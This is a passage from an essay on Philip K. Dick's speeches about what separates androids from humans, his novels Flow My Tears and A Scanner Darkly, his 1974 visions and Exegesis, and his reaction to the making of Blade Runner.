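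Dick contrasted the android with the teenagers he knew in California. He preferred a boy who smuggles four friends into a drive-in cinema in the trunk of his car to a protester who sits down in front of a troop train, because he thought the protester belongs to one organised force opposing another, while the boy simply doesn't agree that he has to obey a printed sign. He also admired the "phone freaks," who had discovered that a toy whistle from a cereal box gave the tone that marked an idle telephone line, and who made free calls around the world. He said the government already had the equipment for George Orwell's dictatorship, but nobody was listening to the government. If the dictatorship did come, he said, the right ethics would be to "cheat, lie, evade, fake it, be elsewhere."

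Near the end, Dick said "God bless her" about a girl who had taken Coca-Cola from a truck. She was driving behind it, and when it parked, she loaded as many cases as she could into her car. She and her friends drank free Coca-Cola for weeks, and then she returned the empty bottles to the store for the deposit.

Lawrence Sutin, who edited *The Shifting Realities of Philip K. Dick* (1995), doubts that this will convince readers who live in high-crime neighbourhoods. Dick was not entirely convinced either, as earlier in the same speech he mentioned that he usually locked his car to protect his shopping and owed Westinghouse $840 for a burglar alarm.

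Dick drew a better distinction elsewhere in the speech. He said that an android in trouble repeats one gesture, like an insect raising its wings again and again, while a human being tries one response after another as each fails. He had watched an eighteen-year-old, deserted by her boyfriend and her family, get through something he thought would have been too much for him. She changed because she had to, which has little to do with being erratic or breaking rules.

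### The machine that stops to help

Dick wrote *Man, Android and Machine* (1975) for *Science Fiction at Large* (1976), a British book of lectures from a series held at the Institute of Contemporary Arts in London between January and March 1975. He quotes a journal dated March 1975, so he almost certainly finished the text near the end of the series or later. Sutin records when Dick delivered two of his other speeches but doesn't mention him delivering this one.

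Here Dick calls the android a thing that cruelly deceives us into taking it for one of ourselves. He adds almost at once that it doesn't matter to him whether the thing came from a laboratory, and he asks us to look for "a difference of behavior." That rules out Barlow's objection that the definition separates androids from humans only by their origin. One of Dick's examples is Pris in *We Can Build You*, who has a human mother but lacks warmth. He says a person without empathy is the same as an android built without it. Barlow is more convincing when he says that Dick never arrived at a single definition, and that after *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* the androids in his fiction are people who have lost their humanity.

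Dick says a machine can be human, just as an unfeeling person can be an android, because "human" describes "a way of being in the world" and has nothing to do with origin. If a machine breaks off its normal operation to help you, he says, you will gratefully call it human, but a scientist will no more find that humanity in its circuits than earlier scientists found the soul in a particular organ. Dick had already written machines of this sort, such as the taxi in *Now Wait for Last Year* that gives a man humane advice about his wife. The Voigt-Kampff test in *Do Androids Dream* measured involuntary feelings through signs such as blushing, which a taxi cannot show, and Dick now judges a machine by what it does.

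A spectator who doesn't help is the opposite of the helpful machine. In *Ubik*, Joe Chip drags himself up a staircase, cold and close to death, while someone watches. Dick writes "That is the android, to me" of a figure who sees this and doesn't help, and he says such a figure is perhaps more frightening than Jory, the killer.

Dick admits that behaviour can mislead. For years he had believed that the devil has a metal face, and he had given Palmer Eldritch steel teeth and an artificial hand. Now he suspected that the metal was a war mask with a kind man behind it, and that a gentle face could just as easily hide a killer. So one helpful act proves little, since a swindler might also help. Dick says only that telling the kind man from the killer takes more cunning than he had supposed.

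By the end of the essay, Dick has also reversed his Vancouver argument. In 1972 he had called making a free man serve someone else's purpose the greatest evil imaginable, and he had made no exception for good purposes. Now he writes that people are gloves God puts on to move things about, and he is thrilled by the thought that the universe controls when each of us will unfold. He had experienced the visions he called 2-3-74 in between, and he now trusted whoever was using him. But he doesn't explain why his earlier objection to using people wouldn't apply to a kind user.

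### The person who refuses

Sutin says that Dick wrote *How to Build a Universe That Doesn't Fall Apart Two Days Later* (1978) as a speech but probably never delivered it. In it, Dick brings the audience greetings from Disneyland, mentions his flight, and closes with "Thank you." The Marginalian's *How to Build a Universe* (2013) describes it as a 1978 speech. The text first appeared in print in 1985, three years after his death.

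Dick says that his two lifelong questions, what is real and what makes an authentic human being, are one question. He says governments, corporations, religious groups and the media manufacture false realities, and television puts them straight into people's heads. Police shows, for instance, teach children to be passive and cooperate, because the police always win. He distrusts the power of the people who make these worlds but not their motives, and he points out that he also invents worlds for a living. He worries that fake realities produce fake humans, who then make more fake realities and sell them to everyone else.

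Dick still had no better definition of reality than the one he had given in 1972, when a Canadian student asked him for a single sentence: "that which, when you stop believing in it, doesn't go away." He was more confident about what makes someone human. The authentic human, he said, instinctively knows what he should not do and will "balk at doing it", even if he and the people he loves suffer for it. Dick had in mind small refusals by ordinary people whose names nobody remembers.

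This standard is stricter than the one in the 1972 speech, since people now have to know right from wrong. It is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the piece. Dick first says that false realities turn people into fakes very quickly. Later he says that false realities never reach the heart of a true human being, and that children in particular can't be corrupted. He could reply that anyone who gives way was never authentic, but then no example of a corrupted person could disprove his claim.

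### Four cases

The three texts give Dick three signs of humanity: unpredictability, kindness and refusal. They do not pick out the same individuals.

| | Unpredictable (1972) | Kind (1975) | Refuses to do wrong (1978) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pigeon that goes on inspecting parts | No | Nothing to judge by | Arguably, if it would starve before rejecting a good part |
| The machine that stops to help | Yes, unless someone programmed it to stop | Yes | Unknown, until someone gives it a wicked order |
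| The girl who steals the Coca-Cola | Yes | To her friends | No |
| A cold but law-abiding person | No | No | Only if he would disobey a wicked law |

The pigeon is the most awkward of these. In 1972 Dick imagined an android in its place, announcing that it might be dying of hunger but would be damned if it rejected a perfectly good part. He meant this as a joke about a rigid mind. But in 1978 his hero was someone who wouldn't do what he thought wrong, whatever the consequences, and the starving android fits that description. Dick had given an answer of sorts in 1972, when he said the pigeon's life was worth more than accurate inspection. It is a good answer, but it depends on which rules are worth dying for and no longer on predictability.

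The girl shared her stolen Coca-Cola but gave no thought to the driver who had to explain the missing cases. Dick called the theft "ethically questionable," and she did not balk at it. So the person he praised in 1972 failed his later standard, at least that afternoon.

A cold person can still act humanely. In *The Man in the High Castle*, Tagomi refuses to sign the order that would send Frink to his death. Another official might refuse because he believes the order is wrong, while feeling nothing for the prisoner. By Dick's 1978 account, this official would be an authentic human being. By his 1975 account, the official would be an android because he lacked empathy, but also a human because he helped.

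Unpredictability is the hardest of the three to defend, because it is not a sign of goodness. A murderer who chooses victims at random is less predictable than a nurse who turns up every morning. A person who refuses a tyrant is also predictable to a tyrant who knows him. Nor is unpredictability a sign of freedom, since the artificial assassin in *Solar Lottery* is unpredictable by design but remains the plotters' tool throughout.

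The objection stands because Dick recommended lying and cheating as an ethics in 1972. He could reply that he was asking what is human, not what is good, and he did say that "the most base schemes of human beings" were preferable to anything a machine does by reflex. But his advice was really a form of protection, since rulers have trouble using people they can't predict. In the later texts he still looks for the moment when someone breaks off what he was set to do, but he is stricter about the reason. Boredom was enough in Vancouver, but by 1975 the reason has to be somebody else's need, and by 1978 it has to be the knowledge that the act is wrong.

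### *Flow My Tears, the Policeman Said*

Dick wrote *Flow My Tears, the Policeman Said* between 1970 and 1973, before and after the Vancouver speech. It came out in 1974 and won the John W. Campbell Memorial Award. Jason Taverner, a television star with millions of viewers, wakes up in a cheap hotel and finds that nobody has heard of him. He has no identity papers, and in the novel's United States, where police surround the university campuses, a man without papers can end up in a labour camp. Kathy, the nineteen-year-old who forges new ones for him, is also a police informer. Late in the book, a drug kills Alys, the sister of the police general Felix Buckman, and Buckman decides to blame Taverner for her death although he knows Taverner is innocent. The police coroner explains to Buckman that the drug Alys took also pulled Taverner into a world where he had never existed.

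In Vancouver, Dick called this making a man into a means. Buckman does it coolly and to protect himself. Then he flies home in tears, lands at an all-night gas station and embraces a black man he has never met. Neither his job nor his interests require the embrace, and it doesn't help Taverner. Buckman's actions could support calling him either an android or a human.

According to the Encyclopedia, the book mainly covers old ground. In *Goodbye and Hello* (2015), a revision of his 2002 essay, Suvin complains that the main plot turns appear without preparation. He is right about the drug, which arrives very late and explains far too much. He does admire six pages about a rabbit that tries to overcome its biology, though he finds them isolated from the rest of the story. They are less isolated when read alongside the Vancouver speech, because a rabbit that won't behave like a rabbit is the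 opposite of Dick's pigeon.

Dick came to believe that the novel held a message he had not put there. In the 1978 text he says he had unknowingly retold parts of the Book of Acts, which has a Roman official called Felix, a man called Jason, and a meeting on the road between Philip and a black stranger. Jason shelters a fugitive in Acts, whereas the novel's Jason Taverner is a fugitive himself. Dick treats this reversal as a further sign of design, but a reader who counts both matches and opposites as signs will usually find some.

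### *A Scanner Darkly*

The title of his next solo novel, *A Scanner Darkly* (1977), comes from the Vancouver speech. St Paul wrote that we see "through a glass darkly," and Dick wondered whether someone would replace the glass with an infrared scanner. He decided that this was too paranoid and suggested instead that the scanner sees into us darkly, too dimly to figure us out, which he found reassuring.

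In *A Scanner Darkly*, Bob Arctor lives with other drug users in a run-down house in southern California. He is also Fred, an undercover narcotics agent. At work he wears a "scramble suit," which projects fragments of a million and a half different faces, so even his superiors don't know who he is. They order him to watch Arctor. Scanners record everything in the house, and Fred reviews the recordings, editing himself out just enough to protect his cover. Substance D, the drug he has had to take to pass as a user, is cutting the two halves of his brain off from each other, and he begins to think of Arctor as somebody else. He can no longer see into himself clearly, and he hopes the scanner can.

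Suvin calls the book powerful and almost unbearable, Dick's first masterpiece since *Ubik*. But he objects that no real police force would let its agents hide their identities from their own commanders, and that Dick never faces the contradiction of a police force that is hateful yet fights something worse. The scramble suit is certainly implausible, but without it Fred could not be ordered to spy on himself. The contradiction is harder to excuse as an oversight, since Dick built the ending on it.

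The people in Arctor's house are much like the young people Dick praised in 1972. They are funny, idle and impossible to organise, but none of this saves them, and one of them informs on Arctor. Dick had told the Vancouver audience that he had seen too many lives ruined by street drugs, but he focused more on prescription drugs. In the novel, a street drug does the damage he had blamed on hospitals. By the end Arctor has become "Bruce," a patient who repeats what others say and does what they tell him.

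The girl with the Coca-Cola from the 1972 speech reappears in *A Scanner Darkly* as Donna, a young woman Arctor loves, who hates the Coca-Cola company and boasts of robbing it. She turns out to be a federal agent. Her superiors suspect that New-Path, which runs the treatment centres, also grows the drug, and only a patient with no mind left could get onto its farms unnoticed. Donna has let Arctor destroy himself so that he can be that patient. Her cause is a good one and she grieves over what she has done, but Arctor never agreed to it, so in the speech's terms she has made him into an android.

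Bruce goes to work on a New-Path farm and finds small blue flowers, the source of Substance D, hidden among the corn. The manager tells him he can't see them. When nobody is looking, he picks one and puts it in his shoe as a Thanksgiving present for his friends. He can barely think, yet he breaks the rules to do something kind. Taking the flower is also exactly what Donna's side sent him there to do.

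## What were the Exegesis and the last novels, and what did he see of Blade Runner?

Dick drafted *A Scanner Darkly* in 1973. In February and March 1974 he had a series of visions, which he called 2-3-74, and he spent much of his last eight years trying to explain them.

### The visions

By Dick's account, the Exegesis and the last novels began at his front door in Orange County, when a pharmacy sent a young woman with painkillers after a dentist had removed his impacted wisdom tooth. She was wearing a gold necklace with a fish on it, and when Dick asked about it, she said the early Christians had used the sign. He said he remembered at once who he was, and that he and the woman were secret Christians hiding from the Romans. He called this "anamnesis", Greek for the loss of forgetfulness.

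More followed in March. Jackson (2011), in *The Exegesis of Philip K. Dick*, describes two sleepless nights when Dick saw bright images, which on the second night looked to him like hundreds of thousands of modern paintings. He baptised his baby son Christopher at home. He heard dire messages from his radio even when it was unplugged. He felt that a second, more decisive personality was inside him, and at times he took it for a first-century Christian named Thomas. Then he received a warning through a beam of pink light that Christopher was in danger, and doctors found a hernia that needed an operation.

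Dick told Boonstra (1982), in *Philip K. Dick's Final Interview, June 1982*, that he had also heard a woman's voice now and then since high school, but only when he was falling asleep or waking up. Many healthy people hear voices at those moments, so this part of the story needs no special explanation.

The rest is harder to explain. The critic Erik Davis reports in Burning Shore's *PKD's Divine Interference* (2024) that Dick's biographer Sutin considered temporal lobe epilepsy the most likely physical cause. According to The New York Times' *The Exegesis of Philip K. Dick* (2011), the journal's editors also allow for a stroke or brain damage from drugs. A seizure might produce the lights and the feeling of revelation, but it wouldn't explain how Dick knew that his son had a hernia. That knowledge is his best evidence that he had learned something from outside himself. It isn't very strong,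 because a father at home with a baby may notice that something is wrong before he is aware of noticing it.

Davis adds that the visions closely resemble *Ubik* and *Palmer Eldritch*, and he concludes that the visions and the novels came from the same imagination. Dick saw the resemblance too, but he decided that the novels had been unconscious forerunners of the visions.

### Eight thousand pages

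The Exegesis was Dick's attempt to explain his visions. He wrote it mostly by hand and often through the night, following one idea over as many as a hundred sheets, and left more than 8,000 pages at his death. He drew on the Gnostic gospels, Parmenides, *The Tibetan Book of the Dead* and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He also searched his own novels for clues, including those he later wrote about the visions.

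In the Exegesis, Dick usually put forward a theory, criticised it some pages later, and then criticised the criticism. In Library of America's *Jonathan Lethem on the “Exegesis” of Philip K. Dick* (2011), Lethem says that Dick "begins the book a hundred times", getting up every morning, throwing everything out and announcing how the universe really works.

Dick had several explanations for the fish necklace. In one, the woman was a secret Christian and the fish was a password. In another, human DNA stores a memory of our heavenly origins, and the fish released it. Dick also considered that the right half of his brain had woken up and begun speaking to the left. He took this idea partly from the psychologist Julian Jaynes, who had argued that ancient people heard one side of the brain as the voices of gods. From one theory to the next, Dick's idea of who had contacted him changed from God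 to an alien to himself. He used several names for this mind, including Zebra and VALIS, for Vast Active Living Intelligence System.

Dick kept returning to one hypothesis, which he expressed as "The Empire never ended." He believed he had seen ancient Rome showing through modern California, and he concluded that Rome had never fallen. It had continued under other names as what he called the Black Iron Prison, and Richard Nixon's administration was its latest form. In a chronology he worked out at one point, real time had stopped in AD 70, when the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem and the last people carrying a kind of living information from God were killed. In his account, the information survived in a jar of Gnostic books buried at Nag Hammadi in Egypt and returned to history when the books were found in 1945.

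In this scheme the centuries between the Rome of the apostles and the California of 1974 are false, so Rome lies directly beneath California, much as 1998 lies beneath the 1950s suburb in *Time Out of Joint*. Nothing could disprove this, because the prison would look to its inmates like an ordinary street in Orange County. It makes better sense as a political image, a concise way for Dick to express his view that rulers in every age used much the same methods.

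Dick left the pages unnumbered and in no order. His friend Paul Williams sorted them into 91 folders and kept them in a garage for several years. The 2011 selection, edited by Pamela Jackson and Jonathan Lethem, runs to 976 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A baffling work from Philip K. Dick discussed at ALOUD* (2011). The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction puts that at only about 15 per cent of the whole. Two years before the selection appeared, Lethem had warned that the manuscript was often dull and had no chance of being a lost masterwork. He and Jackson chose the best material and cut the repetition, so the version most people read is much more orderly than Dick's manuscript.

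Some of the Exegesis is very good. In a 1980 passage, Dick calls it the terrible law of the universe that individual creatures suffer so that something beautiful and lasting can come into existence. He thinks the suffering and the beauty should count equally, and he is horrified that the suffering always counts for less. The passage could also describe a novelist who uses his friends' lives for material.

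### From Metz to *VALIS*

Dick presented some of these ideas in autumn 1977 in a speech titled "If You Find This World Bad, You Should See Some of the Others," which he gave as guest of honour at a science fiction convention in Metz, France. Open Culture's *Hear Philip K. Dick’s Famous Metz Speech* outlines its argument. Dick proposed a second axis of time, at right angles to the usual one, with alternate presents along it. He described a being called the Programmer-Reprogrammer that keeps changing the variables while a Dark Counterplayer works against it, and each round produces a somewhat better world. He said our memories change to match, but a trace of a rejected world occasionally gets through.

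Dick claimed to remember one of those worlds in detail, the police state of *Flow My Tears, the Policeman Said*, and he now believed that his novels had been autobiographical without his knowing it. But he didn't need a buried memory to write them. He had read about the Nazis for years before starting *The Man in the High Castle*, and there were police on American campuses in 1970.

The audience left bewildered. A reader commenting on Open Culture's article blames last-minute cuts, saying that Dick and his French interpreter cut different passages, so the French version did not match the English speech. The mismatch would have been confusing, but the full text is also hard to follow.

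Dick had already tried to turn the visions into fiction in 1976, when he wrote a fairly conventional novel that came out after his death as *Radio Free Albemuth*. He told Boonstra that he had dropped this version and reused it as the plot of a film that the characters in *VALIS* go to see. For *VALIS* he went back to the picaresque, an old kind of novel in which a rogue tells his own adventures in everyday speech. He wrote the novel in two weeks in November 1978, and Bantam published it in 1981.

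*VALIS* has two protagonists. Horselover Fat has had Dick's visions, including the pink light, and is writing an exegesis of them. His friend Phil Dick, a science fiction writer, narrates the book and reports Fat's theories with affection and alarm. The narrator admits early on that the two are the same man. Fat's name is a translation of Dick's, since "Philip" comes from the Greek for "lover of horses" and *dick* is German for "fat".

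In *VALIS*, Dick can put a theory and his objections to it in one conversation, while in the Exegesis the objections might come ten pages later. This makes the novel much funnier. Another friend, Kevin, wants to ask God why his cat had to run in front of a car, and no system that Fat invents can answer him. Dick printed passages from the Exegesis at the end of the novel, which Lethem says he did in no other. Lethem adds that these passages are far clearer and more compressed than most of the manuscript.

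The Encyclopedia describes Fat and Phil as a man who is mad and a man who is not, and as a double portrait of the author. Dick blurs this division as the book goes on. The friends find the new Messiah, a two-year-old girl, who tells Phil that Fat is part of himself. Fat disappears, and Phil is well. Then the girl dies and Fat comes back, so Phil, the supposedly sane narrator, is not a reliable judge of anyone's sanity.

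*The Divine Invasion* (1981) moves these concerns to a future of spacecraft and colonies, where the God of the Old Testament is a young boy who has forgotten who he is. *The Transmigration of Timothy Archer* (1982) is a realistic novel based on the death of Dick's friend Bishop James Pike in the desert. The narrator is a woman who sees through the bishop and loves him.

### A goat, a bounty hunter and ten drafts

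Dick had distrusted Hollywood since about 1973, when the producer Herb Jaffe held an option on *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* and his son Robert wrote a script. Dick thought the script was so crude that he took it for a rough draft. When Robert Jaffe flew down to discuss it, Dick asked whether he would like to be beaten up at the airport or at the apartment.

Hampton Fancher, an actor who wanted to make films, became interested in the book in 1975. He told Lofficier and Lofficier, in *Detective Future Past*, that he didn't like science fiction but saw something commercial in a bounty hunter who chases androids. Dick's agent couldn't say where Dick was, and Fancher gave up. He then ran into Ray Bradbury on a Los Angeles street and got Dick's telephone number from him. Fancher and Dick met three times without reaching an agreement, and Jaffe still held the option. When it expired in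 1978, Fancher's friend Brian Kelly bought it within a day for about $2,000. The producer Michael Deeley turned the project down twice before Fancher wrote a script Deeley liked.

Fancher's early drafts followed the novel fairly closely. He dropped the religion of Mercerism after the first draft because he didn't know what to do with it. When Ridley Scott agreed to direct, the story was still about a man trying to earn enough to buy a real goat. Fancher fought for a year to keep the goat in the script, but he lost. David Peoples, who took over the script, said that Scott had wanted to dwell on the animals but that the filmmakers never found a way to make them important.

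The film's main change from the book is that nobody needs a live animal to feel like a decent person. According to Time's *That Old Feeling*, Dick said in 1968 that he considered the novel his best work because it dealt with the misfortunes of animals. A few artificial animals remain in the film, including an owl and a snake, and the Voigt-Kampff test still includes questions about animals. But Deckard no longer kills androids to pay for a goat, so his bounty hunting loses its nastiest irony.

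Peoples joined in November 1980, after Fancher had refused some of Scott's changes, and finished his version the following February. Carpenters were already building the sets, and when Peoples cut an ambulance from a scene, he learned that it had been built. He thought the word "android" was overused, so he made "replicant" from what his daughter, a scientist, had been telling him about cell replication. The fan site's history of *Blade Runner* gives the dates and the origin of the word.

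### The $400,000 novelization

Dick had seen an earlier script and hated it. He told Boonstra that the writers had cleaned the meaning out of his book and left "a fight between androids and a bounty hunter." He imagined visiting the set, hearing Harrison Ford threaten an android, and leaping at Ford's throat, with the guards then sending for tranquillisers. He was still angry in June 1981 because nobody had shown him the rewrite Peoples had finished four months earlier.

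By then he was also fighting the film company over a novelization, a cheap paperback retelling of the film that the company wanted to sell in place of the original novel. Dick's agency calculated that he would make at least $400,000 if he wrote it, plus a share of the merchandising, and about $12,500 if the original was reissued instead. He was told to aim the novelization at twelve-year-olds. The company also suggested hiring someone else, such as Alan Dean Foster, and at one stage threatened to stop Dick's publisher from mentioning the film on the novel's cover.

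Dick refused and wrote *Timothy Archer* for $7,500. He said turning his best novels into hack work was a punishment fit for Dante's Inferno. He also told Boonstra that he might try to write a bestseller, find that he lacked the talent, and disgrace himself for nothing. He was just as unsure about *Timothy Archer*, since he hadn't written a mainstream novel in more than twenty years.

The company gave in, and Del Rey reissued the novel in May 1982 as *Blade Runner*, with the original title in brackets underneath. It sold more than 325,000 copies. The agency's estimate of $12,500 was probably much too low.

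### What Dick saw

Dick's change of heart about Blade Runner began with a local news report on KNBC that showed some of the film's special effects. "It was my own interior world," he told Boonstra. He wrote to the station, which passed his letter to the Ladd Company, one of the film's backers, and the company sent him Peoples's script. He called the script "simply sensational" and thought the novel and the film would each lead people to the other. In a second interview with Boonstra, in September 1981, he was optimistic about the film.

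Dick suspected that his stand over the novelization had made the film-makers go back to his book, and he believed they had recruited Peoples by showing it to him. Peoples says he hadn't read the book and worked only from Fancher's script, which he thought was so good that it frightened him. Much of what Dick admired in the rewrite may therefore have been Fancher's.

On 11 October Dick watched a second television segment, a few minutes long, on Channel 7, and wrote that night to Jeff Walker at the Ladd Company. In the letter he says that science fiction has become "inbred, derivative, stale", that *Blade Runner* will give it a new start, and that the film has justified and completed his life and work. He had dreaded the film that summer but had been won over by September. Letters of Note, which prints the letter, instead credits the October broadcast with changing his mind.

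Bright writes in *Once More With Feeling* that in December Scott invited Dick to see about twenty minutes of effects footage. The journalist Paul Sammon, who was covering the production, recalls in LAist's *Philip Dick wasn't crazy about his novel being adapted into 'Blade Runner'* that Dick sat in silence, asked to see it again, then asked how Scott had known what was going on in his head. In January, Dick wrote to a friend that the opening was "simply beyond belief" and that he expected to see a rough cut of the whole film in late February, but he never saw it.

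### Androids and replicants

Bright says that Dick and Scott never agreed about the replicants. He thinks Dick saw androids as fakes who could only perform feelings, while Scott's replicants are rebels who look after one another and mourn their dead. Fancher had been moving toward Scott's view for several drafts. He wanted Deckard to discover that the thing he was killing for being a machine was less mechanical than he was. Peoples was interested in whether someone who was made rather than born is still a person.

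Bright's view of Dick fits the novel, as the spider scene shows. It is less fair to the later Dick, who in his 1975 essay was willing to call a machine human if it stopped to help someone. At the end of the film, Roy Batty, the last of the escaped replicants, has Deckard at his mercy and saves his life. Batty is human at that moment by Dick's later standard, and Scott and his writers arrived at the same idea without the essay.

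Dick probably didn't know how far they had gone. Photographs of Rutger Hauer as Batty delighted him, but he called Batty "the Nordic superman that Hitler said would come marching out of the laboratory." He said the novel had grown out of his research into the Nazis for *The Man in the High Castle*. He still saw Batty as the enemy. The scene that complicates this view comes in the last minutes of the film, which he saw only in pieces.

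### After March 1982

Dick had a stroke at home in February, and neighbours found him unconscious. Timberg writes in *Philip K. Dick’s legacy emerges from the maze of death* that he regained consciousness in hospital before more strokes and a heart attack killed him on 2 March 1982. He was 53 and owed his publisher another science fiction novel, *The Owl in Daylight*, but had only outlined it, partly because *Blade Runner* had left him too excited to work.

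The film opened on 25 June and did badly against *E.T.* and *Star Trek II*. Some critics found it slow, and a *Los Angeles Times* reviewer called it "Blade crawler," but the science fiction writer Norman Spinrad judged it "a minor masterpiece at the least." The version in cinemas had a voice-over and a happy ending that Dick had not lived to see. Charles Platt, who published part of the Boonstra interview that autumn, wondered whether Dick's first suspicions had been right. Later versions removed the voice-over, and home video helped the film's reputation grow through the 1980s.

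Many of Dick's novels were out of print when he died. Jackson's claim that his standing with publishers was non-existent is too strong, because he had a two-book contract that paid about $22,500 for the science fiction novel, three times as much as for *Timothy Archer*. But readers did have trouble finding his books. His daughter Isa looked for them in every shop and library she visited in the 1980s and never saw one. Paul Williams, now his literary executor, and the agent Russell Galen spent those years getting the old novels back into print and the rejected mainstream ones published for the first time.

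In 2007 the Library of America, which publishes standard editions of major American writers, issued four of Dick's 1960s novels in one volume, and it added two more volumes in the next two years. By then the films had made his plots familiar to people who had never read him. Henry Farrell and Dan Wang (2026), in *Does Silicon Valley Dream of Philip K. Dick?*, argue that technology companies claim the bright, star-faring futures of Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke while building a future closer to Dick's, with deranged billionaires and hallucinated worlds. They consider him a great writer for our time, though a poor one for his own.
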